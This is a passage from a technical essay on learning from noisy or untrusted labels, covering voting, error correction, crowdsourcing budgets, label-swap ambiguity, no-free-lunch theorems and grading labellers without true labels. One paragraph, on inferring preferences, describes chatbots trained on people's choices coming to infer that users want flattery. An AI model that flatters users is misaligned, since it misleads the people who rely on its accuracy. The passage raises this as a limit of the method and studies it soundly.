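Keeping only the majority answer discards useful information. With η = 0.3, a unanimous vote of three is right about 93% of the time, while a two-to-one vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single label. The full vote provides 0.31 bits about the item, compared with 0.25 for the majority answer alone. Three labels on three different items would have provided 0.36 bits in total, because repeated labels on the same item partly duplicate each other.

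### Asking the same labeller again

These gains require each new label to have an independent chance of being right. If a labeller's error on an item is fixed, like that of the annotator who knew no medicine, asking again produces the same answer. The second answer L₂ is then a copy of the first, L₁, so I(Y; L₂ | L₁) = 0. If η = 0.3, a user who treats three identical answers as independent will believe the label is 93% likely to be right, when the correct figure is still 70%.

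Asking different people may not help either. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, point out that majority voting has no benefit if everyone gets the same items right and the same items wrong. If all members of a crowd are right on the same 70% of items and wrong on the rest, the majority vote is 70% accurate however many people vote. Suppose instead that each member has a 90% chance of being right on half of the items and a 50% chance on the other half. The average is again 70%, and three votes raise it only to 73.6%, compared with 78.4% when all items are equally hard.

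An average error rate is therefore not enough to predict what repeated labelling will achieve. The result also depends on how errors vary between items and whether different labellers make the same ones, which a later section covers.

### Learning the rule from noisy labels

Fixed errors do less damage if the user wants to learn the rule f and asks about each item only once. If these errors fall at random across the items, they partly cancel out over a large sample, and the learned rule can be more accurate than the labeller.

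*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) works out how many examples are enough to learn a rule when some labels are wrong. It illustrates the problem with a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller thoroughly during a training period. Occasionally a search misses a hidden package, or someone has planted contraband on an innocent traveller, so a share η of the examples have the wrong label. The official wants a rule that misjudges at most a share ε of travellers, and accepts a probability δ that the training fails to produce one.

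Suppose the official knows that the true rule is one of N candidates. If the labels contain no errors, any rule that conflicts with even one example is wrong, and (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough to eliminate all the bad rules. When some labels are wrong, even the true rule will conflict with some examples, so the official chooses the rule that conflicts with the fewest.

To see why this works, take a candidate that misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either when the candidate is wrong and the label is right, or when the candidate is right and the label is wrong. Its disagreement rate is

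d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. A rule with an error above ε disagrees more often, by at least ε(1 − 2η). The sample has to be large enough to reveal this gap, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap of a given size grows with the inverse square of that size. Angluin and Laird's proof shows that

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. The next table uses their values for the customs official, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, and assumes 1,000 candidate rules.

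| Error rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 57,565 |

These numbers are upper limits, and an official may manage with far fewer examples. At η = 0, for instance, the elimination method needs only 55. But the number needed does rise steeply as η approaches one half. For η close to 0.5, the information per label is about 0.72(1 − 2η)² bits, so halving the distance between η and one half cuts the information to a quarter. Any learning method then needs about four times as many labels to make up for the loss.

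At η = 0.3 the searches are right 70% of the time, yet 3,598 of them are enough to find a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. This improvement is possible because the official already knows that f is one of 1,000 rules. If every pattern of yes and no over n travellers were possible, N would be 2ⁿ, and the bound would require more examples than there are travellers. The row of apples with a single dividing point differs from the row with 128 possible patterns in the same way.

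The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird show can be intractable. And it depends on the errors being random. If searches consistently miss packages in prams, the rule that best fits the examples may be one that clears everyone with a pram, and more examples will only make the official more confident in it. An adversary who chooses the errors can do even more harm, as a later section explains.

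*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) deals with error rates that vary between items. The factor 1 − 2η then becomes 1 − 2η(x), with a separate value for each item x. A user who knows the error rate for every kind of traveller can correct for the prams, but this requires much more information than a single average error rate.

### Correcting for the errors

Most machine-learning systems minimise a loss ℓ(y, a), the penalty for predicting a when the label is y, rather than simply counting disagreements. Many loss functions penalise a confident mistake more than a less confident one.

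If a labeller's error rate is η, the average loss on its labels is 1 − 2η times the loss on true labels, plus 2η times the loss on labels chosen by coin toss. If the loss only counts mistakes, every rule gets half of the coin tosses wrong, so the second term is the same for all rules and does not affect the choice between them. If the loss depends on confidence, the second term penalises confident rules, even when they are right. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* treats this penalty as a form of regularisation, which engineers often add on purpose to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

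A user who knows η can remove the distortion. Natarajan and co-authors introduced a method for this in 2013, which van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extended to many other kinds of faulty data. Write −y for the opposite of label y. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(y, a) = [(1 − η) ℓ(y, a) − η ℓ(−y, a)] / (1 − 2η).

The corrected loss, averaged over the labeller's errors, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Suppose the error rate η is 0.3 and the ordinary loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is then −0.75 when the prediction matches the noisy label and 1.75 when it doesn't. A correct prediction matches the noisy label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A wrong prediction matches it 30% of the time, so its average is 0.3 × (−0.75) + 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.

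The same idea corrects simple counts. A textbook chapter, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, shows how to recover a true frequency from noisy labels by subtracting the error rate η and dividing by 1 − 2η. If a labeller with η = 0.3 marks 34% of e-mails as spam, the true share is (0.34 − 0.3)/0.4, or 10%. The division magnifies chance variation in the sample. An error of one percentage point in the 34% becomes 2.5 points in the corrected figure, or 10 points if η is 0.45.

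Many labellers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), an earlier version of van Rooyen and Williamson's theory, gives a corrected loss for this case too. The correction works unless the labeller's error rates for the two classes sum to 1, because the labeller then says "yes" equally often for both classes and the label is independent of the truth. One example is a labeller who always says "no", whose error rate is 1 when the true answer is yes and 0 when it is no. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, shows that a user who does not know the two rates can still minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the classifier's error rates on the two classes.

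Van Rooyen and Williamson wanted to help people decide which data to buy. Suppose a crowd worker with η = 0.3 charges 10 cents per label, and a specialist with η = 0.1 charges more. Their upper bound on the learner's loss implies that the specialist is worth up to 24 cents per label, and their lower bound implies 20. Angluin and Laird's factor implies 40 cents, and comparing the information per label gives 45. All four figures are at least twice the crowd worker's price, but they vary widely because most of them compare worst-case guarantees rather than actual performance.

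### The smallest budget for a given accuracy

Repeating each question and taking a vote is an obvious way to get accurate labels from inaccurate workers, but it is expensive. Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, calculated the lowest possible cost of accurate labels by treating the true labels as a message and the workers as noisy channels that carry it to the user.

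Two quantities determine the limit. A user who tolerates a share D of wrong labels in the final dataset needs only 1 − H(D) bits per item, assuming balanced classes. Each answer supplies at most 1 − H(η) bits. The user therefore needs at least

(1 − H(D)) / (1 − H(η))

answers per item. The next table compares this limit for D = 1% with the number of independent votes that a simple majority would need.

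| Error rate η | Lowest possible number of answers per item | Votes per item for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 31 |

The limit is lower because it allows questions about several items at once. In Lahouti and Hassibi's example, a worker sees three photographs and is asked which belong together. If there are only two groups, four of the eight conceivable patterns of "same" and "different" are impossible. The worker cannot choose any of these four, which prevents some errors. Engineers use similar redundancy to protect data on a scratched disc, where each extra bit helps to check many others.

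It is doubtful whether a real crowd could get close to the limit. The proof applies to very large datasets and to questions that the user fixes in advance, and it assumes that the error rate does not depend on the difficulty of the question. An efficient code might require questions such as "Is the number of spam messages among these twenty odd or even?", and people would make more mistakes on those than on a single e-mail. Lahouti and Hassibi warn that different questions take different amounts of effort, and leave the effect of difficulty on errors to later work. So the limit is more useful for ruling out budgets that are too small than for setting one.

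They also show how much it helps to know each worker's error rate. Suppose 40% of workers always answer correctly and 60% toss a coin. The average error rate is 30%, and a user who knows only that average needs at least 7.7 answers per item to reach 1% error. If the user can tell the two groups apart, the minimum falls to 2.3, because each answer then provides 0.4 bits of information on average.

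Users can save money by deciding what to ask next based on the answers so far. In a vote of three, a user can collect two labels and buy a third only if the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a full vote but, at η = 0.1, uses an average of 2.18 labels per item instead of 3. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, note that earlier theory had found little benefit in adaptive schemes. In a more general model of crowd work, they find a fundamental gap between adaptive and fixed schemes and give an adaptive scheme that reaches the best possible trade-off. According to *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), a user with a small budget should set aside the few most ambiguous items and spend the money on easier ones.

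### One label on many items, or several on few

Someone who builds a test set often wants to find out which of two classifiers (programs that assign items to classes) is more accurate, rather than to get every label right. Many well-known test sets have several labels per item, which their designers combine by majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that for comparing classifiers, it is usually better to label more items once each.

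In their model, a user can collect at most k labels and chooses an odd number m of labels per item, so the labels cover k/m items. The user picks the classifier that agrees with more of the majority labels. Suppose the better classifier is more accurate by ε, and each majority label is right with probability q. If all errors are independent, the better classifier's expected lead in agreement is (2q − 1)ε per item.

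Voting enlarges the lead by raising q. With three votes per item, the lead grows by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each helps more, because it makes a given lead easier to detect by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

Suppose two classifiers have accuracies of 70% and 80%, and 300 labels are available to compare them, each right 75% of the time. By a normal approximation, labelling 300 items once each identifies the better classifier about 91% of the time, while labelling 100 items three times each and using the majority label does so about 85% of the time.

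The comparison with √3 relies on bounds that could be looser for one design than for the other, so it doesn't prove the result. Dorner and Hardt prove it for large enough budgets using Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of a rare outcome shrinks as a sample grows. For smaller budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of settings and found no meaningful exception, so they conjecture that the result always holds.

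Ranking two classifiers is easier than measuring the accuracy of either, so the user doesn't need to know q. It is enough that each item's label is more likely right than wrong, which is a much weaker assumption than the corrections above require. A user who wants the exact accuracy of one classifier may do better with several labels per item.

The result also requires unlabelled items to be easy to obtain, since the single-label design uses m times as many. This is reasonable for photographs from the internet but not for biopsies. The worse classifier must also not match single labels more often than the better one. If it has learned the labellers' mistakes, for example because its training data included part of the test set, it may score higher on single labels however large the test set is, and voting can then reverse the ranking. Finally, voting must not improve the labels much more on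 items where the better classifier is right than on those where it is wrong. When Dorner and Hardt let labels be less accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right, single labels still did better in two thirds of the settings they tried.

The theorem covers two classes and a fixed number of votes. Dorner and Hardt accept that an adaptive scheme, such as paying for a third label only to break a tie, could make repeated labels more competitive.

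The theorem does not apply to training, where the evidence is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, in which several labels per item worked better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy. They also cite Chen, Yu and Bowman, who found in 2021 that single labels on more items worked better for fine-tuning language models when the labels had realistic errors.

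## One labeller whose error rate is unknown

The corrections for a labeller's errors all require its error rate η. A user with no trusted labels cannot measure η, and cannot work it out from one labeller's labels, however many they collect. Any explanation of those labels fits equally well if every true label is reversed and the error rate is changed from η to 1 − η.

### The label swap

Let f be a rule and f̄ its opposite, which outputs yes wherever f outputs no. A labeller makes independent errors at rate η. If f is the true rule and f(x) = yes, the labeller reports "yes" with probability 1 − η.

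Now suppose that f̄ is true and the labeller's error rate is 1 − η. The true label of x is then no, so a "yes" is a mistake, which has probability 1 − η, the same as before. The probabilities also match for items where f(x) = no. Since errors on different items are independent, the probability of a whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities for each item. The two explanations therefore give every possible set of labels the same probability.

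Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one makes the evidence more likely than the other does. The explanations "f, with 10% errors" and "f̄, with 90% errors" make any set of labels equally likely, so a user who starts at even odds between them will still be at even odds after a million labels.

Unequal error rates do not help. Suppose a labeller misses 30% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary mail. If we swap the two classes, the same labels fit a labeller who misses 90% of spam and flags 70% of ordinary mail. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, note that when the error rates in training data are unknown and the total noise has no limit, swapping the classes turns any solution into another one.

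### Three kinds of ignorance about errors

The swap does not determine how much the user can learn from the labels about everything else. That amount depends on what the user believes about the errors and is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose there are n items and the user considers all 2ⁿ patterns of true labels equally likely, so the uncertainty is n bits. Let E be the list of which labels are wrong, and suppose E is independent of the true labels. Once the user has seen the labels, each possible E corresponds to exactly one pattern of true labels, and all of those patterns were equally likely beforehand. The labels therefore reveal nothing about E. The user's remaining uncertainty about the true labels is the uncertainty about E, which gives

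I(Y; L) = n − H(E),

where Y and L now stand for all n true labels and all n reported labels.

If the labeller is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, E has two possible values and H(E) = 1, so the labels provide n − 1 bits.

If the labeller makes independent errors at one fixed rate, and the user considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the uncertainty about each error averages

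∫₀¹ H(η) dη = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

Not knowing η adds a little more uncertainty, but this grows only with the logarithm of n, so it becomes negligible per item. For large n, the labels therefore provide about 0.28 bits per item. The exact value for any n follows from the probability of a particular pattern with k errors, which is 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

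If the user considers all 2ⁿ patterns of errors equally likely, H(E) = n and the labels provide nothing.

| What the user believes about the errors | Bits from 10 labels | Bits from 100 labels | Bits from 1,000 labels | Chance that two items with the same label share a true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right or all wrong | 9 | 99 | 999 | 100% |
| One fixed rate, unknown | 1.6 | 25 | 274 | 67% |
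| Any pattern, all equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In all three cases, the user starts out thinking each label is as likely to be wrong as right. The user learns nothing about E from the labels, so the probability for each item stays at 50%. The 999 bits therefore don't help a user who must say whether a particular e-mail is spam.

In the first two cases, the labels do show which items belong together. If the labeller is all right or all wrong, the labels separate the two classes perfectly, but the user doesn't know which class is which. If the error rate η is fixed but unknown, each group may contain items from both classes. Two items with the same label share a true class if both labels are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is (1 − η)² + η², which averages 2/3 over all rates.

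De Wynter's claim is true in the precise sense given by the last row of the table. A user who has no prior information about the true labels and considers every pattern of errors equally likely cannot annotate data with this labeller. But this user, who claims to know nothing about the errors, has the same expectations about them as a user who is certain that the labels are fair coin tosses, because coin tosses also make all 2ⁿ patterns equally likely. Both users give ten labels a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being correct, while a user who is unsure only of the error rate gives them a 1 in 11 chance.

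The user with no expectations about the errors cannot learn from testing the labeller either. Suppose 999 checks find 999 correct labels. Half of the error patterns still possible include an error on the thousandth item, so its label still has only a 50% chance of being correct.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved a general form of this result in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. A learner tastes six of them and predicts whether the other two are tasty. Four combinations of answers are possible for those two, and any pair of predictions is entirely right in one combination, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If the four are equally likely, every method has an expected accuracy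 of 50%, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever past bowls suggest.

The same reasoning applies to a labeller, with "correctly labelled" in place of "tasty". The pattern of errors is then a rule that assigns right or wrong to each item. A user who considers all such rules equally likely learns nothing about the remaining labels by checking some of them.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the uniform prior behind the theorem. Someone who held that prior would think tomorrow's sky was as likely to be green as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that the uniform prior amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. That assumption is exactly right for a labeller who tosses a coin.

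*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform prior as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a belief to defend. Wolpert warns, however, that showing the world to be non-uniform does not justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm also has to suit the way the world is non-uniform. For example, a user who knows that the labeller is either all right or all wrong has ruled out all but two of the 2ⁿ error patterns, which is far from uniform. The user still has no reason to prefer copying the labels to reversing them, since both have an expected accuracy of 50%.

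Expected accuracy is a poor guide to the value of such labels, though, because one more bit of information would make them perfect. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish "data-only" methods, which take data and return a conclusion, from "model-dependent" methods, which also take explicit assumptions and have guarantees relative to those assumptions. If de Wynter's claim is about methods that take only labels from an untrusted labeller, the no-free-lunch theorems support it. The useful question is then which assumptions are enough, and what happens if they are false.

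### What breaks the symmetry

If the labeller is either always right or always wrong, one trusted label provides the missing bit of information and settles every other item. But if that label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the user has a 5% chance of getting every label wrong, rather than a certainty of getting 5% of them wrong.

We learn much less from one trusted label if the labeller has a fixed but unknown error rate. Finding one label correct raises the probability that each of the others is correct from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that the labeller is better than chance from 1/2 to 3/4. Larger trusted samples, which a later section covers, let us estimate the error rate more precisely.

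The trusted item also has to come from the same task. A labeller who has swapped the words "cat" and "dog" will still do arithmetic correctly, so an arithmetic test would not reveal the swap.

A user may assume that the labeller is right more often than chance, so that η is below one half. If every rate from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, each label has a 75% chance of being right, up from 50% without the assumption. But the assumption adds at most one bit to what the labels reveal, however large the dataset is, because it only decides between an error rate of η and one of 1 − η.

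A user who wrongly assumes that the labeller is right more than half the time can make more errors than the labeller does. Suppose the labeller is right 40% of the time and the user picks the rule that agrees with the most labels. The true rule agrees with 40% of them and its opposite with 60%. If both rules are candidates, a user with enough labels will choose the opposite rule and be wrong about every item. Further labels will only make the user more confident in that rule.

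The assumption isn't safe on unfamiliar tasks. In de Wynter's West Frisian experiment, GPT-4.1 was 51.5% accurate with the unfamiliar rubric. With about 500 test items, that is too close to 50% to tell whether its true accuracy was above or below half.

**A known class imbalance.** Suppose the user knows that 10% of e-mails are spam, and the labeller makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Let p be the true share of spam and q the share that the labeller marks as spam. Then q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, so

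η = (q − p)/(1 − 2p).

If the labeller marks 26% of e-mails as spam, η is 0.16/0.8, or 20%. If it marks 74%, η is 80% and the user should reverse the labels. An 80% error rate could also produce the 26% figure, but only if 90% of e-mails were spam, which the user knows is false. Knowing only which class is rarer would be enough to rule out this alternative, though η would remain uncertain.

The method becomes less precise as the classes approach equal size. At p = 0.45, the formula multiplies any chance variation in q by ten, and at p = 0.5 it has no solution. A wrong value for p also produces a wrong error rate. If 20% of e-mails are really spam, a labeller who marks 26% as spam has an error rate of 10%, but a user who believes that only 10% are spam will calculate an error rate of 20%. A user who is wrong about which class is rarer will reverse a good set of labels.

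Assuming equal error rates is riskier than assuming a value for p. If p = 0.1 and a labeller marks a random tenth of the e-mails as spam, then q = 0.1 too and the formula gives η = 0. The user will believe the labels are perfect, but they are right 82% of the time and contain no information about which e-mails are spam.

**Items whose class is certain.** Blanchard and colleagues deal with unequal and unknown error rates. Their example comes from nuclear safeguards, where detectors have to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Fission produces both, so nobody can collect a pure sample of neutrons to train on, and up to about half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays.

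Two conditions together make it possible to determine the error rates and the true classes. First, the share of wrong labels among items marked "yes" and the share among items marked "no" must sum to less than 1. Second, the classes must be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither class's distribution of items is a mixture of the other's distribution and something else. Roughly, this holds if some kinds of item belong almost entirely to one class and other kinds almost entirely to the other.

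Suppose a labeller wrongly flags 20% of ordinary mail and misses 30% of spam, and these rates are the same for every kind of e-mail. It marks 20% of the newsletters the user subscribed to as spam, though none are, and 70% of lottery announcements, all of which are. For kinds that mix spam and ordinary mail, the figure falls between 20% and 70%. The user can therefore find both error rates without knowing the true share of spam in any kind, because the lowest figure is the rate of wrong flags and 100% minus the highest is the rate of missed spam.

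But the user does need to know that low flag rates mean ordinary mail. Otherwise the newsletters could all be spam, with the labeller missing 80% of it, and the lottery announcements could all be ordinary mail, with the labeller wrongly flagging 70%. Mutual irreducibility does not rule out this label swap. Blanchard and colleagues rule it out with the limit on total noise, which is the better-than-chance assumption in a form that allows for two error rates. Knowing the class of one pure kind of mail would also rule it out. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes a similar approach using "anchor points", examples guaranteed to have correct labels.

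If no kind of e-mail is pure, the calculated error rates are too high. For example, if the purest kinds are 10% and 80% spam, the same labeller marks 25% of the first and 60% of the second as spam, and the user concludes that it flags 25% of ordinary mail and misses 40% of spam. Blanchard and colleagues show that their solution is always the one with the most label noise consistent with the data, so it counts real overlap between the classes as labeller error.

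In the row of apples, every candidate rule labels the apples ripe from some point onward. The opposite of such a rule would label the less ripe apples ripe and the riper ones unripe, which the user has already ruled out. The only candidates that are opposites of each other are "all ripe" and "none ripe". If the user is wrong about which end of the row is riper, the correct rule is not among the candidates.

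More labellers can also help. *InstanT* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates. A later section examines when those assumptions hold.

### Inferring what people want

Developers train chatbots partly on labels that people give by choosing between pairs of answers, and treat each choice as evidence of what the person wants. Someone who keeps choosing the more flattering answer may want flattery, or may want accuracy but be easily swayed.

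*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a general form of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). In annotation, R corresponds to the labelling rule f, p to the labeller's pattern of errors, and p(R) to the labels.

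Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Similarly, for any pattern of true labels, there is a pattern of errors that produces the labels the user sees. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible under some possible reward function.

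Economists and computer scientists already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function, even when the person's planning is not in doubt. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", which is an arbitrary score for each situation. If an observer adds to each action's reward the average change in score it causes, discounting the later score like any future reward, the new reward function fits the expert's behaviour equally well. This ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which includes reward functions that recommend opposite actions. Reward functions that differ only by a potential recommend the same behaviour in the environment where the observer saw it.

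As with labels, one of the two unknowns is easier to find when the other is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people's beliefs are easier to infer from their behaviour when the reward can be treated as known, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing.

#### Does simplicity help?

The usual response to a no-free-lunch theorem is to favour simple explanations. For labels, this rules out most patterns of errors, since "always right" takes far fewer words to describe than a random list of a thousand errors. It does little to rule out the label swap, because "always wrong" is about as short as "always right".

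Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same thing happens with preferences. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner p and reward R explain someone's behaviour, so do the negated planner −p and the negated reward −R. Given any reward, −p does what p would do given the opposite reward, so the two negations cancel out. Negating both adds very little to the program, so the two explanations are of similar complexity, even though they attribute opposite preferences to the person.

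They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. These two explanations give her opposite reward functions. The steps in her decision could show which one is right, but only to someone who already knew what each step meant.

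Explanations of similar complexity can still differ in length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so if negation took ten bits, the observer would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But which explanation is shorter can depend on the programming language, and no observation of the person can correct a bad choice of language.

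Armstrong and Mindermann also find three degenerate explanations that are close to the simplest possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In the second, the person wants only to do whatever they do, and succeeds. The third negates both parts of the second, so the person wants to avoid everything they do and always fails. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the first explanation, or the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

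A user could rule out these three with a couple of bits of information, but many slightly less degenerate explanations would take their place. Inferring preferences is therefore harder than interpreting a labeller who is either always right or always wrong, where one trusted label is enough to tell which.

#### Is the reasonable explanation really more complex?

Simplicity misleads the observer in this second way only if the explanation that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but do not prove it. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, between people and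 even within one person, and thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple formula for it.

These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but it must also be more complex than its rivals, which is harder to show. Every degenerate explanation contains a program for the person's behaviour. If the shortest such program applies the person's real planner to their real reward, the reasonable explanation is no longer than the degenerate ones that use the same program. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the reasonable explanation also specifies how far each action in every situation falls short of what the person wants, while the degenerate explanations give trivial values, such as zero everywhere. The reasonable explanation must therefore be longer unless there is a short way to calculate those shortfalls from behaviour alone. Nobody has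 found such a method, which is some evidence that none exists.

Their argument may also prove too much, because a similar problem arises in physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and they could always give a degenerate explanation in which the universe starts empty and a single law lists everything that happens. They still seem to do well by preferring simple theories. One difference is that physicists mostly want predictions, and explanations that fit all possible observations make the same predictions, whereas an assistant that is supposed to help someone needs the reward function itself. This is only a partial difference, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other initial conditions, and degenerate laws don't help them work that out.

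A more practical objection is that people talk about their preferences. Someone who watches television and says "I should be exercising" seems to be telling the observer that watching television is a mistake. This is useful evidence if the observer assumes that such remarks are usually sincere and well informed. Without that assumption, the remark is just more behaviour to explain. Asking a labeller whether its labels are reversed has the same problem, since a labeller who reverses every answer will say no. None of these objections rules out the negated explanation, whether or not the reasonable one is complex.

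Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which do not come from observation. Since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions. Most methods for inferring preferences assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the negated explanation, just as assuming better-than-chance accuracy rules out the swapped labels. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If someone who wants accurate answers reliably chooses flattering ones, a system that assumes noisy rationality will infer that they want flattery, and more of their choices will strengthen that inference.

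Researchers are looking for weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do, without assuming that their behaviour is fixed or noisily optimal from the start.

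## Several labellers and when their agreement is evidence

The user cannot work out a labeller's error rate from that labeller's labels alone. If several labellers judge the same items, the user can also see how often each pair agrees. With three labellers, the three agreement rates are enough to work out each labeller's accuracy, provided their errors are independent and the user can rule out the label swap.

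### Grading three labellers without any true labels

Write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Assume that the two classes are balanced, that each labeller makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, and that the labellers are conditionally independent. A labeller with accuracy α reports the true label Y with probability α and its opposite, −Y, with probability 1 − α. Its report is therefore L = YR, where R is +1 when the labeller is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average value of R is

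c = α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1,

which is 1 for a labeller who is always right, 0 for a coin-tosser and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Multiplying two labellers' reports on the same item cancels the unknown true label, since Y² = 1, and leaves L₁L₂ = R₁R₂. The errors are independent, so the average of this product is the product of the averages, c₁c₂. The user can measure this average as the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, because L₁L₂ is +1 when the labellers agree and −1 when they don't.

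Labellers with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have c values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Over many items, the user would see the following.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 62% | 0.24 |
| First and third | 56% | 0.12 |
| Second and third | 54% | 0.08 |

To find c₁, multiply the two products that involve the first labeller and divide by the one that doesn't:

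c₁² = (c₁c₂)(c₁c₃)/(c₂c₃) = 0.24 × 0.12/0.08 = 0.36.

So c₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. If it is 0.6, then c₂ = 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 and c₃ = 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, which gives the correct accuracies. If it is −0.6, the other two are also negative, and the accuracies are 20%, 30% and 40%. This is the label swap again. Adding labellers does not remove it, because flipping every true label and subtracting every labeller's accuracy from 100% leaves all the agreement rates unchanged.

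If we assume that the values of c add up to more than zero, we can determine the sign of each one, even if an individual labeller is worse than chance. If the third labeller had c = −0.2, the products of its c with the other two would be negative, and the user would know to reverse its labels.

The accuracies also affect how the user should combine the labels. A majority vote of these three labellers is right 78.8% of the time, which is worse than the first labeller alone. The best rule weights each labeller's vote by ln(α/(1 − α)). This result dates from the 1980s, and *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) extends it to labellers who skip some items. The weights here are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The second and third labellers together cannot outweigh the first, so the user's best guess is always the first labeller's answer. The other two still affect how confident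 the user should be. The answer is 93% likely to be right if both agree with it, and 53% if both disagree.

### Why two labellers are not enough

With two labellers there is only one product. A value of 0.24 fits accuracies of 80% and 70%, but also 90% and 65%, or 100% and 62%. Collecting more items makes the estimate of 0.24 more precise but doesn't show which pair of accuracies produced it. Adding a third labeller who tosses a coin doesn't help, because that labeller's products with the other two are zero and the formula for c₁² then divides zero by zero. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three labellers whose c is not zero.

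Extra assumptions can take the place of the third labeller. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues assume that all annotators have the same error rates, that each is right more than half the time on every class, and that the user knows how common each class is. In the example, both labellers would then have c² = 0.24, and so an accuracy of about 74.5%. That is close to their true average of 75%, but the user cannot tell that one is better than the other. If there are more than two classes, the method also needs classes that annotators confuse with each other to be equally common. For instance, if annotators confused cats, lynxes and cougars with each other but never with birds, the three felines would have to appear equally often.

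A fourth labeller lets the user test the independence assumption. Four labellers produce six agreement rates but have only four unknown accuracies. Each labeller belongs to three different trios, so the user gets three estimates of its accuracy, which should match if the errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes an experiment with four classifiers, each trained on a separate set of five features. The three estimates for each classifier differed by only about 1% and were close to the true values. If the estimates clearly differ, the errors are not independent. Matching estimates are weaker evidence, because four labellers who all follow the same faulty source can also produce them. The next section discusses this problem.

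### Estimating labels and error rates together

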